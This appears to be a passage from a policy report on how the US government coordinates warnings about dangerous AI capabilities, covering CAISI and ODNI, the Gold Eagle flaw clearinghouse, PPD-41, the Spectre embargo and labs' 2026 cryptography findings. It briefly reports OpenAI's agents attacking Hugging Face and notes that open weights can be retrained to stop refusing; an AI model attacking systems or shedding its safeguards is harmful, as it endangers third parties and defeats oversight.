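| **Which labs** | Those that sign agreements | Those that sign agreements, unless Congress adds a duty |
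| **Legal authority** | Existing powers; a new statute for CAISI | A new statute; officials would study further powers |
| **How anyone checks** | CAISI tests, including of internal models | Tests with full access to the weights |
| **How it ends** | Not specified | Not specified |

The plan for CAISI+ comes closer to solving the problem of B's silence, but it only asks the White House to study whether the government needs a right to test models and an incident-reporting system backed by subpoenas. It is no clearer than the memo about what a lab must do once the warning has gone out.

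CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and it would need 80 to 150 technical staff. Part of the setup money would pay for a computing facility, cut off from outside networks, that could resist attacks by foreign states. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. According to the plan, if CAISI+ held a lab's weights without such a facility, the risk of theft would be unacceptable.

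Rosen and Covino also want a bigger CAISI. Their proposed $84 million a year falls within the running costs of CAISI+, so the two plans differ more over who should take the results to the president than over who should test models. Both plans need more money than CAISI had in August 2026, when its budget was under $15 million and it had roughly 30 staff, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

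### Intelligence or civilian leadership

The best reason for the intelligence director to lead, especially on biological risks, is access to secret information. A lab can measure how much its model helps a novice, but it cannot know which groups are seeking a pathogen or which step is holding them back. Hersman argues that companies need such intelligence to design good safeguards, and that existing bodies lack the clearances, secure computers and legal authority to share it. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would begin with biological risks. It would be modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of ODNI that pools what the government knows about terrorism.

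Hersman's centre, however, would be separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. Companies would help govern it, and she leaves open which agency would house it. She also admits that few people at the labs could see the most sensitive material. Clearances are slow and limited to US citizens, so most staff would get summaries with the secrets removed. These summaries would be enough to warn a lab about a danger, but may not give an engineer enough detail to build a filter against it.

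ODNI could also start sooner than CAISI+, which would take more than 18 months to reach full strength, because it already has secure channels and a director who advises the president. But ODNI had serious problems of its own in 2026. Bill Pulte, whom Trump chose as acting director in June, had no national security experience, and Democrats worried that intelligence could be used against the president's perceived rivals, according to WNYC's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*. Jay Clayton, whom Trump also put in charge of a White House task force on AI in October, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) in written answers that members of both parties recognised that ODNI was not working as Congress had intended. He called restoring the public's faith in the intelligence agencies their greatest leadership challenge.

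The law makes ODNI an awkward choice to handle this warning. Clayton described the agencies' work with companies as sharing information about foreign threats, and the FBI as the agency best placed to coordinate within the United States. An American lab's internal test result is not foreign intelligence. ODNI could probably accept it anyway, because Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, allows agencies to keep information about American companies that they collected with consent. The limits would matter more if B refused to talk and someone proposed getting the information without its consent. A civilian agency using a subpoena would raise an ordinary regulatory question, but an intelligence agency seeking the same information would look like it was spying domestically.

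Companies mostly prefer CAISI. OpenAI and others argued for a civilian evaluator, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make a similar case. They think security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, and that CAISI has both the government's deepest AI expertise and the best chance of keeping the labs' cooperation.

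The events of 2026 weaken the argument from trust, though not the one from expertise. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed the export controls that took Mythos offline. A lab has reason to fear any office that might pass its report to an enforcer, whether or not that office is an intelligence agency. Hersman proposes a firewall that would stop regulators and prosecutors from using the shared information to punish a company. This would make B more likely to report, but it would also prevent the hub from supplying the penalty that the game between A and B requires. The hub and the enforcer therefore have to be different bodies, and the enforcer needs its own source of information.

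CAISI, a civilian agency, has not been reliably open either. News of the June pause in its public reports prompted Ted Budd, a Republican senator, to write to two White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Gold's sources said the White House had also told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings. A hub that depends on CAISI for test results cannot work under those conditions, whoever leads it. Still, Congress could require a civilian centre to publish its methods and most of its findings, which would be much harder to demand of an intelligence office.

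Neither ODNI nor CAISI has the obvious expertise to judge a biological result. Horizon notes that three Energy Department national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The most workable arrangement would be for AI labs to deal with CAISI, for CAISI to use those national laboratories for classified tests, and for ODNI to add what it knows about who might misuse the model. The memo already proposes something close to this, and its choice of ODNI matters less than its lack of any agreed action for the AI labs.

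### What the White House took up

For a while the White House considered a plan that went further than Rosen and Covino's. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large centre inside ODNI that would evaluate new models itself, according to a Washington Post report quoted on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Commerce officials opposed the plan, and the June order made the NSA responsible for the cyber threshold instead.

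The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, partly resembles the memo. It gives the federal personnel office 120 days, until 3 October, to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. It also directs ODNI, the NSA and the Defense and Energy Departments to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint attack exercises. The stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and other attacks, so the partnerships need not cover what the models could do if misused.

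The memorandum does not make the intelligence director the hub. It gives the director only one task to lead alone, the study of foreign AI. The director shares several others with the Defense Department and the NSA, including a strategy for managing AI risks and a set of testing methods, but none of them makes ODNI responsible for collecting reports about American labs' models. The memorandum does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department. The published text has no indicators with agreed responses and no emergency council. It defines "AI incident response" only as dealing with AI systems that lose data or stop performing properly, which would not cover the models at A and B because they would be working properly.

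## The clearinghouse for software flaws, and the cybersecurity rules it follows

The federal government has a working channel for dangerous discoveries, but it handles software flaws, not the abilities of the models that find them. Section 2(d) of the White House order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Such a clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and passes them to whoever can fix them. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late.

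### Who runs Gold Eagle and who takes part

The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The order directs the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, described the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as managing Gold Eagle together.

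Reports go into VINCE, an online platform that CISA already used for ordinary flaw reports. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle the cases. The center has coordinated fixes between researchers and software makers since 1988.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for this work, while CERT and CISA have spent decades building them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, would rather restaff CISA, which Congress gave this job before the administration cut the agency back. Using VINCE partly addresses Moussouris's complaint, because researchers who report flaws deal with CERT's analysts and may never speak to the Treasury. It does not reassure banks that worry about who else will read their reports.

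The White House (2026) mentioned open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies in its launch statement but named none of them. Anthropic has said it will take part. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the arrangement included developers of open AI models but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle is broader in this respect than the NSA's review, which excludes open models. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE without joining Gold Eagle.

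### How a flaw moves from discovery to disclosure

If a model finds a flaw in a small open-source software library that hospital software depends on, the researcher running the model can write directly to the volunteers who maintain the library. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to do that first and to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination.

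If the researcher does use VINCE, software merges duplicate reports and ranks the rest. An analyst then follows roughly the procedure in Open Charge Alliance's slides on how CISA handles reports, *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). The analyst checks whether the flaw is already in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. The analyst also opens a case and puts the researcher in touch with the maintainers. The maintainers confirm that the flaw is real, and a laboratory can test how much damage it could do. The maintainers then write a patch. Gold Eagle is supposed to get the patch to hospitals, banks and utilities quickly and tell them which repairs to make first.

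Gold Eagle coordinates the response to software flaws, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out, but it cannot order anyone to fix them. The pressure on slow maintainers comes instead from the custom of publishing flaws after a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently allows 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Full technical details normally wait another 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator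 for the kind of work CERT does.

A maintainer who ignores the report therefore knows that everyone, including attackers, will hear about the flaw anyway. The shorter deadlines make sense because attackers can use AI to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes. But the new deadlines also give volunteers only a third of the time they used to have for the worst flaws.

### Finding flaws has outrun fixing them

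There appears to be no public count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has received or helped to repair. Moussouris had urged the Treasury to set a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The best public numbers come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
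| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The flaws counted at each stage are not all drawn from the stage before, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic and the security firms have not yet reported some confirmed flaws because they lack the staff to do so.

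On 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6 per cent, according to the dashboard text in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith 2026), a post to a security mailing list. After another 164 days the share was about 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that period Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

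VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security firm counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. It counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which accompanies the dashboard. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. That makes 629 the better measure of repair. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates, which is unfair because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

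VulnCheck has a stronger case on the quality of the reports. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes flaws others had already reported and covers only a sixth of the candidates. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that projects can join (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). VulnCheck says the service shifts the checking onto maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

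The backlog is a poor measure of danger, though. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which maintains the catalogue, stressed that more flaws do not automatically mean more risk. The dashboard also leaves out fixes that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft make to their own products. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and nobody tracks how many do.

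Gold Eagle could help most by telling maintainers and hospitals which few flaws matter, because the government knows what foreign hackers and criminals are targeting. It may help less with checking reports. Moussouris said that CERT lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. In that case, the clearinghouse would only move the backlog from the maintainers to CERT in Pittsburgh.

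A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for theft. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in early December House members questioned financial regulators after a breach of a Treasury system. Nothing public connects the breach to Gold Eagle, but it may make banks more reluctant to give the department a list of their weaknesses.

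The Internet Governance Project's *Defending cyberspace* (2026) argued before the launch that decentralised disclosure, led by the AI industry, works better than a state-run hub. The industry has built several hubs. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard started Athena with Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. These hubs spread the risk of theft, and many developers already trust them. However, they lack the secret intelligence that is the main reason to involve the government.

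### Sharing centres and the 2015 Act

Gold Eagle builds on the way American companies have shared warnings about attacks since the late 1990s. In 1998 Bill Clinton signed a directive encouraging each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center, and the banks opened theirs the following year. A bank that spots an attack reports it to the center, which can remove the bank's name and warn the others. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar center for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

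Removing names hides the source of a report when a centre has thousands of members, but there are perhaps five frontier labs. If a centre warned them that an unnamed lab's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the other four would probably guess whose it was within a day. The hub in Rosen and Covino's memo would have the same trouble keeping one lab's secrets from another.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", a term that includes software vulnerabilities, and "defensive measures" against them. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, and rivals do not break antitrust law when they share for a cybersecurity purpose. It also limits freedom-of-information requests and how regulators may use what companies submit, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing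 Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025).

Gold Eagle relies on these protections, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch, but lawyers are not sure how much they cover. Two days later, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The law firm Wiley advised companies to check whether each activity qualifies under the Act and to look for extra protection in the terms of participation. A clearinghouse most needs early reports of flaws that have no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate most over those flaws.

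The Act has also lapsed twice. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expires* (2025). It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and Trump signed a renewal four days later. A stopgap funding measure then moved the next expiry from the end of September to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The Act was therefore in force in the first week of December 2026 but due to expire within days.

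The administration wants a ten-year renewal, and banks and utilities have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Uncertainty about whether the protections will lapse makes it harder for companies to plan.

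Even a permanent Act would do little for labs A and B in the biological example. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something done on or through a computer system that may harm the system or its data. The labs could use the Act to warn each other about hackers trying to steal model weights, or about a software flaw that one of their models has found, but not to compare how well their models help a novice grow a pathogen. The Act also does not permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or information about "future competitive planning", and a release date is a clear example of such planning. The antitrust protection therefore ends at about the point where the labs would start agreeing to hold a model back.

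### PPD-41 and the response to a major attack

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41, or PPD-41, in July 2016 to settle who does what during a major cyberattack. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads help for victims, and ODNI leads intelligence support. The directive's special procedures apply to "significant" incidents, those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few other listed interests. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group can then be formed if the National Security Council's committees order it or two or more agencies request it.

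In December 2020, the FBI, CISA and ODNI formed such a group after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. In March 2021, the White House formed another for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and for the first time invited private companies to join. The White House later said the companies' involvement had helped Microsoft produce a one-click repair tool sooner. It stood both groups down that April because many more victims had installed the patches.

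PPD-41 settles several matters that Rosen and Covino left open in proposing their emergency council. It names the lead agencies, sets a threshold based on harm, and dissolves the group when the joint procedures are no longer needed or a single agency can manage what is left. But the directive gave the agencies no new powers over companies. A private victim runs its own response, and the government offers help.

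The procedures also start only after someone has attacked a computer system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the directive could have applied if officials had judged the harm serious enough. But like Rosen and Covino's emergency council, the group could not meet over a model that had shown a dangerous ability only in tests. An AI version would need to include test results among its triggers.

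### How rival chip makers kept Spectre and Meltdown secret

In 2017 several groups of researchers independently discovered that most modern processors could leak secrets. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program can read passwords or other data from them. The researchers named two forms of this flaw Spectre and Meltdown. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre also affected chips from AMD and Arm.

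Google's security researchers told the three chip companies about the flaws on 1 June 2017. The researchers normally published after 90 days but agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. Under this embargo, the chip makers, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and others prepared fixes in secret. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of Linux, the free operating system, and worked out that something was wrong, so the companies had to publish on 3 January, six days early, after 216 days of secrecy.

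For more than half a year, fierce competitors shared a very damaging secret without the government organising the effort, and they did not tell the government about it. Intel told a House committee that it had not informed the federal cybersecurity team before the news broke because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Chinese customers, including the computer maker Lenovo, had heard before then. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did and had to improvise. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, told the government first about their cryptographic findings in December 2026.

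The Spectre embargo shows that rivals can cooperate under pressure, and it is good evidence that labs could share warnings, but it is hardly evidence that they would hold back products. The chip makers agreed to keep quiet and work on fixes, and every one of them would have been worse off if attackers had learned of the problem early. They kept selling the affected chips throughout, so none had to give up revenue while another collected it. In terms of the game between A and B, a chip maker had very little to gain by breaking the embargo, while a lab that releases a model its rival is holding back may gain customers for years.

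| | Gold Eagle | PPD-41 coordination group | Spectre and Meltdown embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | The Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | The National Security Council, or two agencies that ask | Google's researchers and the chip makers |
| **What triggers action** | A reported flaw | A significant cyberattack | A flaw in several rivals' products |
| **Which measures follow** | Ranking, checking and distributing patches | Investigation, help for victims, intelligence | Secrecy while companies write fixes |
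| **Who is covered** | Volunteers; no public list | Federal agencies and invited companies | Companies that the insiders chose to tell |
| **Legal authority** | The executive order and the 2015 Act | The agencies' existing powers | Private agreements |
| **How anyone checks** | Patches to open code are visible | Agencies report to the group | Leaks show quickly |
| **How it ends** | A patch, then publication | One agency can handle the rest | An agreed date, or a leak |

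### Why a capability is harder to close than a flaw

A software flaw usually has an owner who can patch it. Once the patch is written, the danger shrinks as users install it, and CERT can close the case. But if lab A discovers that its model can guide a novice to a pathogen, its safeguards fix only its own product. Lab B can train a model with the same ability, and so can a Chinese lab some months later. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, anyone who downloads them can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The danger from a capability therefore tends to grow over time, even if the first lab to find it did everything right.

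Spectre resembles this problem more than an ordinary flaw does. The weakness came from the way processors achieve their speed, so software could reduce the leak but not remove its cause, and researchers kept finding related leaks for years. Chip makers had to redesign later processors, which was feasible because a handful of companies design nearly all the world's advanced chips. Dangerous abilities in AI models similarly come from the general training that makes the models useful, but the number of developers capable of that training is rising.

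The publication deadline does not suit dangerous AI capabilities either. Publishing a software flaw hurts a negligent maintainer and lets users protect themselves. If CAISI announced on day 30 exactly how A's model had acquired its biological skill, the announcement would help every developer trying to reproduce that skill. The deadline would have to require something other than publication, such as a report to the government on which safeguards the lab has put in place.

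Several parts of this system are worth copying for AI. The labs could agree beforehand on one office to receive reports, with analysts who can recognise when two labs have found the same thing. Separate teams discovered Spectre independently within months of each other, which suggests that other labs may soon find what one lab keeps secret. Embargoes could have fixed dates and a rule for extensions. A coordination group like the one in PPD-41 could include the labs' engineers. All of this would need a law that protects labs when they share test results, which the 2015 Act does only for cybersecurity.

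An AI group would also need a different test for when to disband. PPD-41's groups could dissolve once enough victims had patched their systems. The nearest equivalent for an AI capability would be that every lab known to have it has put an agreed safeguard in place and defenders have had time to prepare. Part of the arrangement would have to be permanent, because someone would have to keep watching for the next developer to reach the capability.

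Defenders prepare for a model's hacking abilities by repairing software, so the clearinghouse's work bears directly on how long a lab should hold a model back. At the rate maintainers patched Anthropic's findings between May and November, they would complete about 100 repairs during the NSA's 30-day review, against a backlog of more than 4,400. The comparison is rough, since large companies patch faster than volunteers and the most dangerous flaws should be repaired first. Still, a delay tied to repairing the worst known flaws would be easier to justify than a fixed number of days, and it would require Gold Eagle to publish how quickly those flaws are being repaired.

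## The weaknesses in cryptography: two labs report to the government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the only lasting repair is to stop using the affected algorithms, whereas a maintainer can patch the software flaws that go to Gold Eagle.

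### Why a broken algorithm can still be safe for a while

When a browser connects to a bank, the two sides must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be tapping. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. RSA, one of the two main systems, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the other, a computer starts from a known point on a curve and takes a secret number of steps. An eavesdropper who sees the end point cannot feasibly work out the number of steps. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust them because decades of attacks have failed.

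A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has prepared by publishing "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The two labs wrote that their findings do not affect these standards.

The best published attack on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a model found an attack that took only 2¹⁰⁰. That would be about 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. If someone then improved the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. These hypothetical improvements show how a discovery can be alarming without being an immediate threat. But foreign intelligence services can record encrypted traffic now and read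 it once an attack becomes practical.

Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the programmer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was broken. The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). These accounts are consistent with each other, but neither the government nor the labs have confirmed any of them.

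### How the warning came out

Anthropic confused matters on 30 November by publishing separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The research described a theoretical quantum attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that Anthropic had shown it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. The cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. Anthropic thus opened its theoretical results to general scrutiny but kept those about working systems secret.

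On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that day, it described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for national security systems, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption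 Threat*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and different from Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals. The confirmation makes it unlikely that the NSA was exaggerating a minor result, although it comes from a close ally that relied on the NSA for its information.

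The labs chose a much earlier date for replacing the vulnerable methods than either government requires for most of its systems.

| Who must move | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| The most important US federal systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
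| The highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |
| All other US federal systems | 2035 |

The January date was already part of an NSA plan, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the new warning came just before it. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable. NIST promised a faster schedule for retiring old standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, so agreeing on a shared date in 2027 is a costly change and the clearest sign that they take the findings seriously.

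### What the labs and the government coordinated

The government and the labs agreed on the timing of the announcements. The agencies spoke first, the big technology companies endorsed their advice within hours, and the two labs waited three days before describing their own part. Both labs left out the same details and promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

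It is less clear who made these decisions. The labs described consultation, which leaves open whether an official could have stopped them from publishing. On a podcast the next day, Altman said the government had correctly concluded that it gets to decide "who sees what when", but he did not say which official decides or under what law. No public evidence connects the labs' reports to the NSA's review of models before release.

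A few others also learned something before the public did. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, said the company had been briefed. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. There is no public sign that Meta, xAI or any other frontier lab received the technical findings. Those labs would not know which results their own models should refuse to produce unless the government had told them.

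The labs had little reason to break this silence. They could not openly sell an attack on the internet's encryption, and publishing it would endanger their own systems and customers. Like the chip makers that kept Spectre secret, they could keep their existing products on the market. A government request to stop the research itself would be a much harder test of their cooperation.

### The reported pause in research

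The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do that. According to Faisal's summary, it also wanted them to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the NSA. Three days later, a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. One of its two unnamed sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

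The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules, according to the same sources. Staff doing sensitive cryptographic work would need security clearances, the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings, and the companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or which labs they would cover. VandeHei (2026) likened the effort to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

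On 8 December the NSA pushed back against reports that it had asked for a pause, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reporting is still fairly strong. Two news organisations reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman defended the government's control of this research when he could have denied it. The labs' statement also included a warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which would be odd to include if nobody had proposed slowing it. The NSA may be distinguishing between slowing AI in general and pausing one kind of research, or between a request and an order.

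If the reports are right, this is the nearest the United States has come to the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. An agency asked at least three rival labs to stop the same work, and they stopped. In the game between labs A and B, each lab has less to fear from holding back if the other has received the same request. But the request covers only one narrow field, in which a lab loses few customers by waiting.

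Still, Anthropic has lost nearly two months of work to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field if the lead is 90 days, or about a quarter if it is seven to eight months, as Rosen and Covino estimate. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The proposed clearances would add to the problem, since some foreign cryptographers at the labs could lose access to their own results.

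*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argued that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. This is a persuasive objection to stopping the search, because defenders will not replace an algorithm they wrongly believe to be sound. It is less persuasive against keeping a working attack secret, because anyone could copy a published attack within days, while banks and governments need years to replace their encryption. The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted would continue the search but keep the results secret, so it is easier to defend than a complete stop, provided it can tell someone outside the NSA what it finds.

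### Secrecy orders in 1978, and a voluntary review

The NSA had a similar dispute with university researchers almost fifty years earlier. Until the 1970s it had little competition in American cryptography. Then academics invented public-key cryptography and began publishing methods that anyone could use, including foreign governments whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

In the spring of 1978 two groups of inventors who had applied for patents received secrecy orders instead. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler for citizens' band radio. The orders, issued under an invention secrecy statute, meant they could go to prison for discussing their work. Both went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested publicly. The government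 lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order against Davida a bureaucratic error.

The orders were a poor tool even for the NSA. They reached only people who applied for patents, while most academics published papers instead, and they drew attention to the inventions the agency wanted to hide. Inman decided to seek an understanding with the universities, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Davida, the public-key pioneer Martin Hellman and the NSA's general counsel.

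In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. The agency would reply promptly and, if it saw a danger, explain its concern as far as secrecy allowed and suggest changes. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author remained free to publish. Davida alone dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research and were unnecessary.

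The arrangement worked reasonably well for some years. By the late 1980s authors had submitted about 200 papers, and the NSA had objected to only a handful. This suggests the agency used its influence sparingly. The figures don't show how much dangerous work the review caught, because submission was voluntary and the authors most determined to publish could skip it.

The limits of voluntary review became obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on fast encryption software. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Nobody prosecuted him, and the paper soon spread widely. By then cryptography had become an international field with its own conferences and a growing commercial market. Fewer authors saw a reason to ask the NSA first, and the practice faded.

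| | Cryptographic findings, 2026 | Voluntary review, from 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | The NSA, by most accounts | A university association; then the NSA |
| **What triggers action** | A lab finds a weakness | An author writes a paper |
| **Which measures follow** | Secrecy, faster migration and, reportedly, a research pause | Suggested changes or a request not to publish |
| **Who is covered** | Anthropic and OpenAI; reportedly Google | Any author who takes part |
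| **Legal authority** | None made public | None; authors volunteer |
| **How anyone checks** | Not public | Published papers are visible |
| **How it ends** | No public date or condition | It fell out of use |

The NSA is in a better position now than in 1981, when anyone could do the research it feared with pencil and paper. Today the most powerful cryptographic research needs models that only a few companies have, so a request to three of them may cover most of the relevant American work. This advantage will last only until a Chinese lab, or someone with a good open-weight model, can do the same research.

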